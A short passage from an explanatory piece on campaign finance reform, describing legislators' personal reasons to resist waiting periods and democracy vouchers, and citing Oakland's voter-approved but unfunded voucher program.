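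Legislators have personal reasons to resist several of the other reforms. A waiting period limits the jobs they can take after leaving office, and vouchers fund their challengers. Fordham notes that every member of Congress won office under the rules that followed *Citizens United*. Voters can sometimes pass such a reform themselves, but they may still need politicians to carry it out. *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing* (Sundberg, 2025) reports that Oakland's voters approved vouchers in 2022, but the city still hadn't funded them three years later.
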